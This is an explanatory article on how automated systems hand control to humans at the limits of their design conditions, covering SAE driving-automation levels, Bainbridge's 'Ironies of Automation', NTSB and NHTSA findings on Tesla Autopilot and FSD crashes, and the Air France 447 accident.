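# Handing control to humans when automation reaches the edge of its operating envelope

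## What an automation envelope is and what can happen at its edge

An automation envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system and showed, by test or proof, that it works. Autopilots, highway driving features, ship steering systems and chemical plant controllers all have one. When conditions move outside the envelope, many of these systems rely on a person to take over, which engineers call a handover. Pilots and plant operators have dealt with handovers for decades. Drivers have started to more recently, and most get no training for them.

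An airliner's autopilot flies the aircraft along a path that the pilots select. To do so it needs, among other things, believable readings of airspeed and attitude, and an aircraft that responds to its controls roughly as the designers expected. These requirements help to define its automation envelope. The flight envelope, by contrast, is the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes at which the aircraft itself can fly. If the airspeed readings fail, the autopilot has left its automation envelope while the aircraft is still well inside its flight envelope, and a pilot can keep it there by hand. Conversely, a working autopilot can carry an aircraft towards speeds at which the aircraft flies badly. In a 1999 Federal Register notice, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed known problems with these systems, including autopilots that can produce hazardous speeds or may attempt maneuvers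 a pilot would not normally expect. The list also included flight manuals with too little information about what the autopilot can and cannot do, which left some pilots with no good way to learn where its envelope ended.

In driving, the standard name for the envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), a term from the engineering society SAE International. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives examples, including a highway feature whose ODD is controlled-access freeways with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction work. A rainstorm or a row of traffic cones puts the car outside this ODD.

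A list of conditions makes the edge look sharper than it is. In another of SAE International's examples, a feature that requires visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded. It steers by its map and the car ahead until the lines return. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature prompts the person to drive. The standard does not necessarily count a brief change like the first as an exit from the ODD. It leaves the feature to determine when a change is serious enough to need a person, so in practice the feature helps determine where its own envelope ends.

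### What a guarantee covers

A safety claim about such a system is a conditional guarantee. Write $E$ for "the stated conditions hold" and $S$ for "the system stays safe". The claim is then

$$E \Rightarrow S$$

and it gives no information about $S$ when $E$ is false. The system may cope perfectly well outside its envelope, or it may fail at once; the guarantee is compatible with both. More evidence of the same kind does not help. Ten thousand safe trips on dry freeways strengthen the case for $E \Rightarrow S$ and leave the case of snow where it was.

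The overall risk splits along the same line:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E)\,P(\text{harm} \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \neg E)$$

Good engineering can push $P(\text{harm} \mid E)$ close to zero. The second term depends on how often the system leaves its envelope and on what is in place to prevent harm when it does. If a hypothetical system spends one hour in a thousand outside its envelope, and one in ten of those hours ends in harm, then harm occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation even if none ever occurs inside the envelope.

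The machine cannot observe $E$ directly. It acts on an estimate from its sensors, and that estimate can be wrong. If the machine estimates that $E$ is false when it is true, the person gets a needless alert. If it estimates that $E$ is true when it is false, it carries on without alerting anyone.

### Who watches the edge in a car

SAE International sorts driving features into levels, three of which matter most for handover. Under the current wording of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 2 feature supports the driver with both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. A Level 3 feature drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. A Level 4 feature also drives under defined conditions, but it can reach a safe state by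 itself, so nobody has to take over to keep the risk down.

The levels differ in who notices the edge. In the 2021 edition, SAE International describes all Level 3 and Level 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce the limits of their ODD, in contrast to Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 feature can therefore fully match its description and still keep steering on a road it wasn't designed for. Many people drive cars with Level 2 features. Global Times reported in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) that Level 2 had a penetration rate of 70.5 percent in passenger vehicles, according to Chinese ministry figures from July 2026.

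At Level 3 the system monitors its own limits, but the condition $E$ now includes a person. The 2021 text assumes a "fallback-ready user", someone qualified to drive and receptive to the feature's requests, at Level 3 but not at Level 4. Fallback is whatever takes over the task, or brings the system to a safe state, when the automation cannot continue. If the user has fallen asleep, the guarantee for the trip as a whole no longer holds, even though the car may drive well until its first request. The Level 3 classification does nothing to keep the user awake. SAE International defines each role by what the design expects of a person, not by what the person does, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver.

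### Three ways to meet the edge

In an unannounced exit, the system leaves its envelope and keeps operating without alerting anyone. Some fatal crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, were of this kind. The automation can even make the exit harder to see. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller hides disturbances by counteracting them, so the readings stay normal until the trouble is too large to control. For example, if one wing of an aircraft slowly grows heavier, the autopilot holds the wings level with more and more aileron, and the pilots, who see level wings, have little reason to look further. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully as humans do.

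In a sudden handover, the system disconnects and gives control to a person with little or no notice. The best-known example is Air France 447, an Airbus whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. SAE International's 2021 definitions include a more ordinary example, in which a camera fails and a steering feature displays a malfunction message and disengages at the same moment, so the driver must steer immediately. SAE International classes a broken camera as a system failure, not an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), but the distinction matters little to the driver because either one ends the conditions on which the guarantee depends.

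The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, limits how much an aircraft's flight path may be disturbed when an automatic control function disengages. The disengagement may cause no more than a "minor transient" under normal conditions and no more than a "significant transient" under rare normal and non-normal conditions. These limits do not address whether the pilots understand why the autopilot disengaged.

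An unannounced exit can also end in a sudden handover. In the heavy-wing example, the autopilot disconnects when it can apply no more aileron, and without warning the pilots have to control an aircraft that already tends to roll.

The remaining way to meet the edge is through a mode change that the person does not recognize. Most automation has several modes that behave differently. An airliner has more than one system that can change mode, and the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) covers autopilots, flight directors (which show the pilot what to steer) and automatic thrust control. Automatic thrust control may hold a chosen airspeed in one mode and leave the thrust unchanged in another. Each mode carries its own conditional guarantee, so a pilot who wrongly believes that the airspeed mode is active is relying on a guarantee that does not apply. This can happen when nothing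 has broken and the machine is well inside the envelope of its current mode. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crash of Asiana 214 and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain all involved crews who misread what their control systems were doing. Bainbridge likened the general problem to a human team in which people do not know who is responsible for what.

Control visibly passes to the person only in a sudden handover. In an unannounced exit or an unrecognized mode change, the person has to discover that there is something to take over.

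### The handover timeline

A handover has six moments, and much of the research on the subject measures the gap between two of them.

1. Envelope left ($t_0$): the conditions stop holding.
2. Exit detected ($t_1$): the system notices, or the person does.
3. Person alerted ($t_2$): in a car, this is the takeover request.
4. First control action ($t_3$): the person deliberately steers, brakes or moves a control.
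5. Stable control ($t_4$): the person has the vehicle or process steadily in hand.
6. Last moment at which harm is avoidable ($t_h$).

Takeover time is $t_3 - t_2$, from the request to the first deliberate action. The time budget is $t_h - t_2$, from the request to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. To prevent the harm, the person's takeover time must be shorter than the time budget, but this does not guarantee success, because the first action may be wrong or too weak. A safer test is whether $t_4$ comes before $t_h$.

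These moments can occur in a different order from the list. The situation determines $t_h$, so it can come at any point, even before anyone has detected the exit. In the best case, the alert comes first. According to SAE International, a Level 3 feature determines whether it is about to exceed the limits of its ODD, issues a timely request, and can continue to drive for at least several seconds afterwards. That works for an edge the feature can foresee, such as the end of a freeway on its map, but a crash scene around a bend gives less notice.

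In a sudden handover, the automation stops at about $t_2$, so the vehicle has no competent controller between $t_2$ and $t_3$. In an unannounced exit, the machine supplies neither $t_1$ nor $t_2$, and the delay lasts from $t_0$ until the person happens to notice. After an unrecognized mode change, the person may act promptly and still make things worse, because the action suits the mode they think is active.

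Designers can extend the time budget for a takeover as well as help the person respond faster. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 feature that loses a radar sensor issues a takeover request and reduces speed while it keeps driving. Slowing down generally pushes $t_h$ later, which gives a slow person more time to respond.

### Bainbridge's argument

All of this assumes that someone can do the job at $t_3$. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reasons to doubt it. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

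It also takes away the practice that those cases need. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine control of strength and timing. After years of watching an automatic controller, an expert may therefore be inexperienced again. An operator in that position has to wait for feedback after each action and cannot easily tell whether it shows a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction. Yet a takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

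Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

An operator taking over also needs to know the present state of the plant. She observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within seconds has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. Operators can't solve this by watching the process continuously. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an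 hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Together, these points form a paradox, because only a person already in control could do the operator's task. They also lead to her least intuitive conclusion, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the most spending on training.

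The two problems have different remedies. Practice can restore a faded skill, and Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. The cases that automation leaves to people stay hard even with practice, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For extreme situations, she therefore wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A person's ordinary record is also a poor guide to how well they will serve as a fallback, because it consists mostly of cases that the machine now handles.

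Her paper makes an argument and cites supporting studies, but it does not measure how fast skill decays or how often takeovers fail. She thought people could be a useful fallback because they are impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, and she sorted processes by how much time they allow. If shutdown is simple and cheap, she thought it should be automatic. If the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, she considered manual shutdown workable. For somewhat faster failures, she thought thoroughly practiced responses could give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

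## Leaving the envelope without a warning: the Tesla Autopilot crashes

Automation can leave its operating envelope without warning because it does not check one of its operating conditions, or because its check misses a change. Tesla's driving features provide examples of both. Autopilot, the company's Level 2 feature, was steering in fatal crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Mountain View, California, in 2018 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, examined all three. It asked manufacturers to prevent such features from working outside their operational design domain (ODD). Tesla replied that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 feature.

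### How a car could detect that it has left its ODD

Some ODD conditions are fixed features of a road that a car can look up. Satellite positioning gives the car's location, and a map gives the class of road, such as a limited-access highway, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. According to the NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Level 2 systems could already use this information to determine whether a road suited their ODD. The check is simple and its result often holds for miles, though an outdated map can make it wrong.

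The car has to sense other conditions as it drives. Camera software that detects lane lines can also estimate how reliable its result is. Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, displays a message that it is temporarily unavailable when it receives too little data from its camera or sensors. A self-check can detect a dead or blocked sensor, and a car with two kinds of sensor can compare their readings.

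Visibility is harder to judge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked Tesla about conditions that a car cannot clear for itself in a letter titled *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA noted that wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. Fog, airborne dust and strong glare may remain. A car that relies on cameras alone then has to use the degraded images to estimate how much they fail to show. If its software detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty or a vehicle may be hidden.

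Any monitor of this kind needs a threshold. Suppose the software computes a score $s$ for how degraded the conditions look and alerts the driver when $s$ exceeds a cutoff $c$. With $E$ again standing for "the stated conditions hold", the two error rates are

$$P(\text{missed exit}) = P(s \le c \mid \neg E), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = P(s > c \mid E)$$

A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more missed exits from the operating envelope. Reducing both requires a more accurate score, which may mean better sensors.

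The trade-off between missed exits and false alarms is worse because exits are rare. Suppose the earlier hypothetical system, which spends one hour in a thousand outside its envelope, has a monitor that catches 99 percent of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. Over 1,000 hours, the driver gets about ten false alarms and one true one. Drivers may learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong. If the car also brakes when the alarm goes off, needless braking on a fast road is dangerous too. Designers therefore have good reasons to raise the cutoff for an alarm, but each increase makes the monitor miss more real exits.

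This trade-off mostly does not apply to road class, because a map lookup seldom gives a false alarm. If a feature designed for freeways keeps driving on a road full of driveways, it is more likely that nobody programmed it to stop than that its monitor failed at a hard task, as may happen in thick fog.

### Delray Beach, second by second

At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, the driver's daily route to work. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and there was a little light before dawn. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a highway with two lanes in each direction, an earthen median, and no traffic signals. In the 5 miles around the crash site, 34 roads and private driveways joined the highway. Tesla's owner's manual described Autopilot as designed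 for limited-access highways with no cross traffic.

A truck pulling an empty semitrailer was leaving a farm on the west side of the highway. Its driver slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. The table gives the sequence of events from the car's data and a security camera. The distances are approximate and assume a constant 69 mph, the speed the cruise control held until impact. The speed limit was 55 mph.

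| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 s | 1,240 ft | The driver turns on cruise control, set to 69 mph |
| 9.9 s | 1,000 ft | The driver turns on Autosteer, which makes Autopilot fully active |
| 7.7 s | 780 ft | From here on, the car detects no steering torque from the driver |
| About 4 s | 400 ft | Another car passes in front of the truck, and the truck then starts across the highway |
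| About 1 s | 100 ft | The semitrailer's brakes come on briefly |
| 0 s | 0 ft | The car hits the side of the semitrailer at 69 mph |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck. The car passed under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The car then coasted another 1,680 feet.

Autopilot alerted drivers who took their hands off the wheel, which it inferred from a lack of steering torque. The first alert came after 60 seconds at 25 mph, about 25 seconds at 69 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph, the car would travel nearly half a mile before the alert. Autosteer had been on for only 9.9 seconds at impact, so the driver could not have received this alert even if he had never touched the wheel.

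The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate either. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed them for crossing traffic. Emergency braking also required the radar and the camera to identify the same object, which they never did. The camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck.

The conditions for using Autosteer were already unmet when the driver turned it on. The system did not detect this or issue an alert, so the driver had to notice the truck himself. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to act. It inferred from the lack of steering torque that he had disengaged from driving, probably because he relied too much on Autopilot. A lack of torque is weak evidence on its own, since hands can rest on a wheel without registering any, but the absence of any braking or steering supports the inference. The NTSB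 found no sign of phone calls, texting, alcohol or common drugs. His wife had described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The contributing factors it listed were an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage from driving and Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted NHTSA for having no way to verify such limits.

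### Williston and Mountain View

The NTSB had investigated an almost identical crash nearly three years earlier. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling east on a highway near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the semitrailer, lost its roof and hit a utility pole, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* again attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also finds that Autopilot's design contributed to the car driver's overreliance on the system, because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. This highway also had cross traffic, so a check of road class could have flagged both crash sites before either trip began.

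A road-class check would probably have allowed Autopilot to operate at Mountain View. On March 23, 2018, a Model X was heading south there on US Highway 101, a multi-lane highway with ramps. Ahead of the car, a gore, which is a paved triangle that drivers are not supposed to enter, separated the through lane from a left exit. The lane markings nearby had faded.

About 5.9 seconds before impact, with the car some 560 feet from the end of the gore, Autosteer steered left towards the gore. Two seconds later the car was fully inside it. The cruise control no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated the car from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph. The car hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph, and the driver died in the hospital. He had not braked or steered, most likely because he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB cited the limitations of Autopilot's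 steering, along with the driver's distraction and overreliance, as the probable cause. It named ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion after a collision 11 days earlier.

It is harder to say whether the car was inside its ODD here. Tesla told owners on the setup screen not to use Autosteer on highways with lane markings that were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", so the faded lines arguably put this stretch of road outside the ODD. Investigators found that the software momentarily lost its prediction of the lane lines as the car steered into the gore, but gave the driver no alert. The software therefore had at least one sign of trouble that its designers had not set to trigger a warning.

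An alert at that moment might not have saved him, because it would have reached a distracted driver less than six seconds before the crash. Lane lines also fade for short stretches on many roads, so a feature that sounded an alarm at every gap would produce many false alarms. Detecting that the car had left its operating envelope at Mountain View therefore required a monitor that could judge lane markings well, while a map could have been enough at Delray Beach and Williston.

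### Who should judge the conditions

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that limit automated control to its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed it (recommendation H-17-41). It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers of Level 2 vehicles had included such safeguards (H-17-38).

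The other five manufacturers, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, described steps they were taking. Tesla sent no official response, but it argued during the Mountain View investigation that, under SAE International's taxonomy, ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." It added that drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads if they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

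NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop a verification method, but would use its enforcement powers if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. This matched the policy of its parent department, which preferred voluntary guidance to regulations that might stifle innovation. The NTSB called the approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. By early 2020 the NTSB had classified both Tesla's failure to respond to recommendation H-17-41 and NHTSA's response to H-17-38 as unacceptable.

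Tesla's appeal to the SAE taxonomy (J3016) fails on its main point. According to the NTSB's summary, the 2018 edition defines the ODD for any "driving automation system", a term that covers Levels 1 to 5. A table in the standard lists the ODD of Level 2 systems as limited. A Level 2 feature therefore has an ODD by definition, and Tesla had published Autopilot's in the owner's manual.

Tesla has a better case on who must enforce the limits, because the 2021 edition of the J3016 taxonomy, published after this exchange, does not call for a Level 2 feature to enforce them itself. But J3016 classifies features and does not certify them as safe. A manufacturer could restrict a feature to certain classes of road without changing its level, since the driver would still have to supervise it.

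Autopilot already enforced other limits. The version that the NTSB examined at Mountain View would not activate outside a set speed range. On roads without a center divider, it held the car to at most 5 mph above the detected speed limit. Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer on highways with a center divider, so the software was capping the speed when drivers did not meet that condition. Tesla had evidently chosen to enforce some limits in software and leave others to the driver.

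Tesla and the NTSB disagree mainly over how far a designer may rely on the driver. Tesla says Autopilot is safe with an attentive driver. That claim is compatible with all three crashes, because the NTSB found each driver inattentive, but it offers no assurance of safety when a driver's attention lapses. The NTSB replied that people are poor at monitoring automation, a subject of extensive vigilance research. It argued that by relying on drivers to stay attentive and choose suitable roads, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system".

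The crashes do not show how much safer a restriction would make driving. The NTSB wrote that the Delray Beach crash might have been prevented if NHTSA had acted after Williston. With Autosteer unavailable, the driver would have had to steer and might have been watching the road, but the truck would still have pulled out in front of him. A restriction would also remove any benefit Autopilot gives attentive drivers on ordinary roads. Comparing the two effects would require crash rates per mile, by road type, with the feature on and off. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with such systems in use, and in 2020 it classed the response to that request as unacceptable too.

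I still think the case for a restriction is strong, because a map check is inexpensive and addresses a condition that Tesla itself had set.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA eventually used its enforcement powers. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into 11 crashes of Teslas on Autopilot at emergency scenes, many of which had warning lights, flares or cones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, through a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to turn on and off, and added checks on its use. It also let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

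These measures are mostly meant to keep the driver attentive, so they are closer to Tesla's view of Level 2 than to H-17-41, under which the feature itself would stay within its design conditions. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own tests of them. It is much harder to show that the update changed how people drive than to confirm that two million cars received it.

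### Whether Full Self-Driving detects its own poor visibility

Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives on city streets as well as highways, so a road-class restriction would do little to define its envelope. Visibility matters more, because FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to warn the driver when it detects that the cameras' view has become too poor.

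In October 2024, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It gave its reasons in two documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned of crashes in similar conditions where, in each case, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

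Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if those cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla announced a technique it called direct photon counting, which it said eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

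The nine crashes show that the monitor can miss an exit from the envelope, but not how often it does. Investigators found these cases because they ended in crashes, so the sample leaves out every foggy drive on which the software worked and every missed exit that ended harmlessly. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that gaps Tesla described in its data and labeling could have led to underreporting during part of the period.

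NHTSA tried to fill such gaps with its letter of July 2, 2026. It asked Tesla for the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its cutoff values and any conditions it cannot recognize. The agency also asked how long the software takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how much time then passes before FSD disengages. These are the early intervals of the handover timeline. Finally, NHTSA asked what changes Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

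An alert can also become easier to miss even if the system's ability to detect problems hasn't changed. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on drivers.

EA26002 also shows a weakness in the argument that the driver should judge the conditions. A driver who sees that the sun is low still cannot tell how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla's publicity may have made that judgment harder. The letter lists posts in which the company claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether these statements matched what the system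 could do. The investigation has not established a defect, and its March documents refer to data that "raise concerns".

### The Benavides verdict

In a Florida lawsuit, a jury had to decide how much of the blame belonged to the manufacturer when a driver plainly was not watching. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at 62 mph when he bent down to look for his phone. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

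In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and a further $200 million. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely to blame. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it. The jury rejected the view that a driver's inattention relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility, but its verdict does not show that Tesla had a duty to restrict Autopilot to particular roads.

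Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In August 2026 a manufacturers' trade association supported the company, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

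## Sudden handover: Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, the automation of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic detected that it had lost the reliable airspeed readings it needed. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm within about two seconds of the first bad reading, and one of the pilots took the controls almost at once. Less than a minute later the aircraft was outside its flight envelope. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, traces the handover to ice crystals that probably blocked the aircraft's speed probes. It lists later causes that include the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognize the stall.

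### How ice disconnected the autopilot

An airliner calculates its speed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a tube that faces into the airflow, measures the total pressure $P_t$, which includes the push of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure $P_s$ of the surrounding air. Below the speed of sound, the ratio of the two gives the Mach number $M$, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

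$$M = \sqrt{5\left[\left(\frac{P_t}{P_s}\right)^{2/7} - 1\right]}$$

At Mach 0.8 the ratio of total to static pressure is about 1.52. When ice crystals collect inside the pitot tube faster than its heater can melt them, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure. If the ratio drops to 1.06, the computer calculates Mach 0.3, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In an example from the BEA, such a blockage at 35,000 feet cuts the displayed airspeed from 272 to 97 knots and makes the altimeter read about 300 feet low, because the computer uses the Mach number to correct its pressure readings. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

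The A330 has three pitot probes, which feed three separate computers. The flight control computers use the middle value of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the flight control computers cannot determine which is right, so they discard both. The autopilot and the autothrust need at least two speed sources that pass similar checks.

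This kind of voting works well when one probe is faulty but poorly when weather affects all three. Two frozen probes can outvote a good one. In two earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

On Air France 447, the three airspeed readings dropped a few seconds apart. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 Coordinated Universal Time, after two of them had dropped. The third dropped two seconds later, and the autothrust then disconnected as well, leaving the engines at their last power setting until a pilot moved the thrust levers.

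The bad readings also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An A330's computers translate sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called a control law. Normal law limits, among other things, the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Past a critical angle, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Under normal law the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

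The flight control computers switch to alternate law when the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Alternate law replaces the stall protection with an audible warning. In the version activated on Air France 447, moving the stick sideways also moved the roll controls directly, whereas in normal law it sets a rate of roll. The pilots therefore had to start flying by hand just as the aircraft lost its stall protection and began to handle differently.

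### Whether the ice lay outside the probes' envelope

The certification rules did not cover the ice crystals that Air France 447 flew into. European regulators required pitot probes to withstand the icing conditions in a standard called Appendix C, which covered supercooled water (droplets that stay liquid below freezing) up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Air France 447 was at 35,000 feet in air of about −43 °C, where the BEA considered supercooled water unlikely.

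From 1995, Airbus's own specification went further than the regulators' requirements by including tests with ice crystals, which it assumed were 1 mm in diameter. But no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions that crews might meet, and scientists did not know precisely the size and density of ice crystals above 30,000 feet, so nobody could have specified exactly where the probes' operating envelope ended. The BEA concluded that large quantities of crystals can exceed the conditions for which manufacturers qualify the probes.

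The rules also required equipment to work in all foreseeable operating conditions, and blocked probes were foreseeable by 2009. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise that ice or water in at least two probes could explain. Nine of them happened in 2008. Airbus had recommended a newer probe in September 2007, and Air Caraïbes decided to fit it to all its A330s after two incidents of its own. On March 30, 2009, two months before Air France 447 crashed, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that the situation did not justify a mandatory change of probes.

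### From cruise to stall

The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest eight minutes before the disconnection. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flight hours, was flying, while the copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547, monitored. It was night, and the turbulence was light.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects. The flying pilot says "I have the controls." As the aircraft rolls right, he moves the stick left and back |
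| 2:10:10 | 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds." The nose is rising towards 11 degrees |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The left speed display becomes valid again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling back |
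| 2:11:42 | 97 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | 263 s | The recordings end at impact |

The handover was fast by the measure of takeover time, since the flying pilot spoke and moved the stick almost immediately, but he never reached stable control. His roll inputs went nearly from one stop to the other, and he pulled back on the stick, starting a climb that the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) puts at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The climb slowed the aircraft, which had lost about 50 knots by the time the left display recovered.

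The pilots had much more time than they used. In the BEA's simulation of the period up to the start of the stall, an aircraft with no pilot inputs would have rolled gradually but changed little in pitch and altitude. The speed readings also recovered on their own, after 29 seconds on the left display and 54 seconds on the standby instrument. If the pilots had kept the wings level and left the pitch and thrust roughly where they were, they would probably have had valid speeds again within about a minute. On the handover timeline, the pilot's first actions moved $t_h$, the last moment at which harm was avoidable, much earlier.

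In cruise at Mach 0.8, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning. At the time, Air France taught pilots to respond by reducing the angle of attack and applying full thrust together, with little loss of altitude expected. The pilot flying applied full thrust but did not lower the nose.

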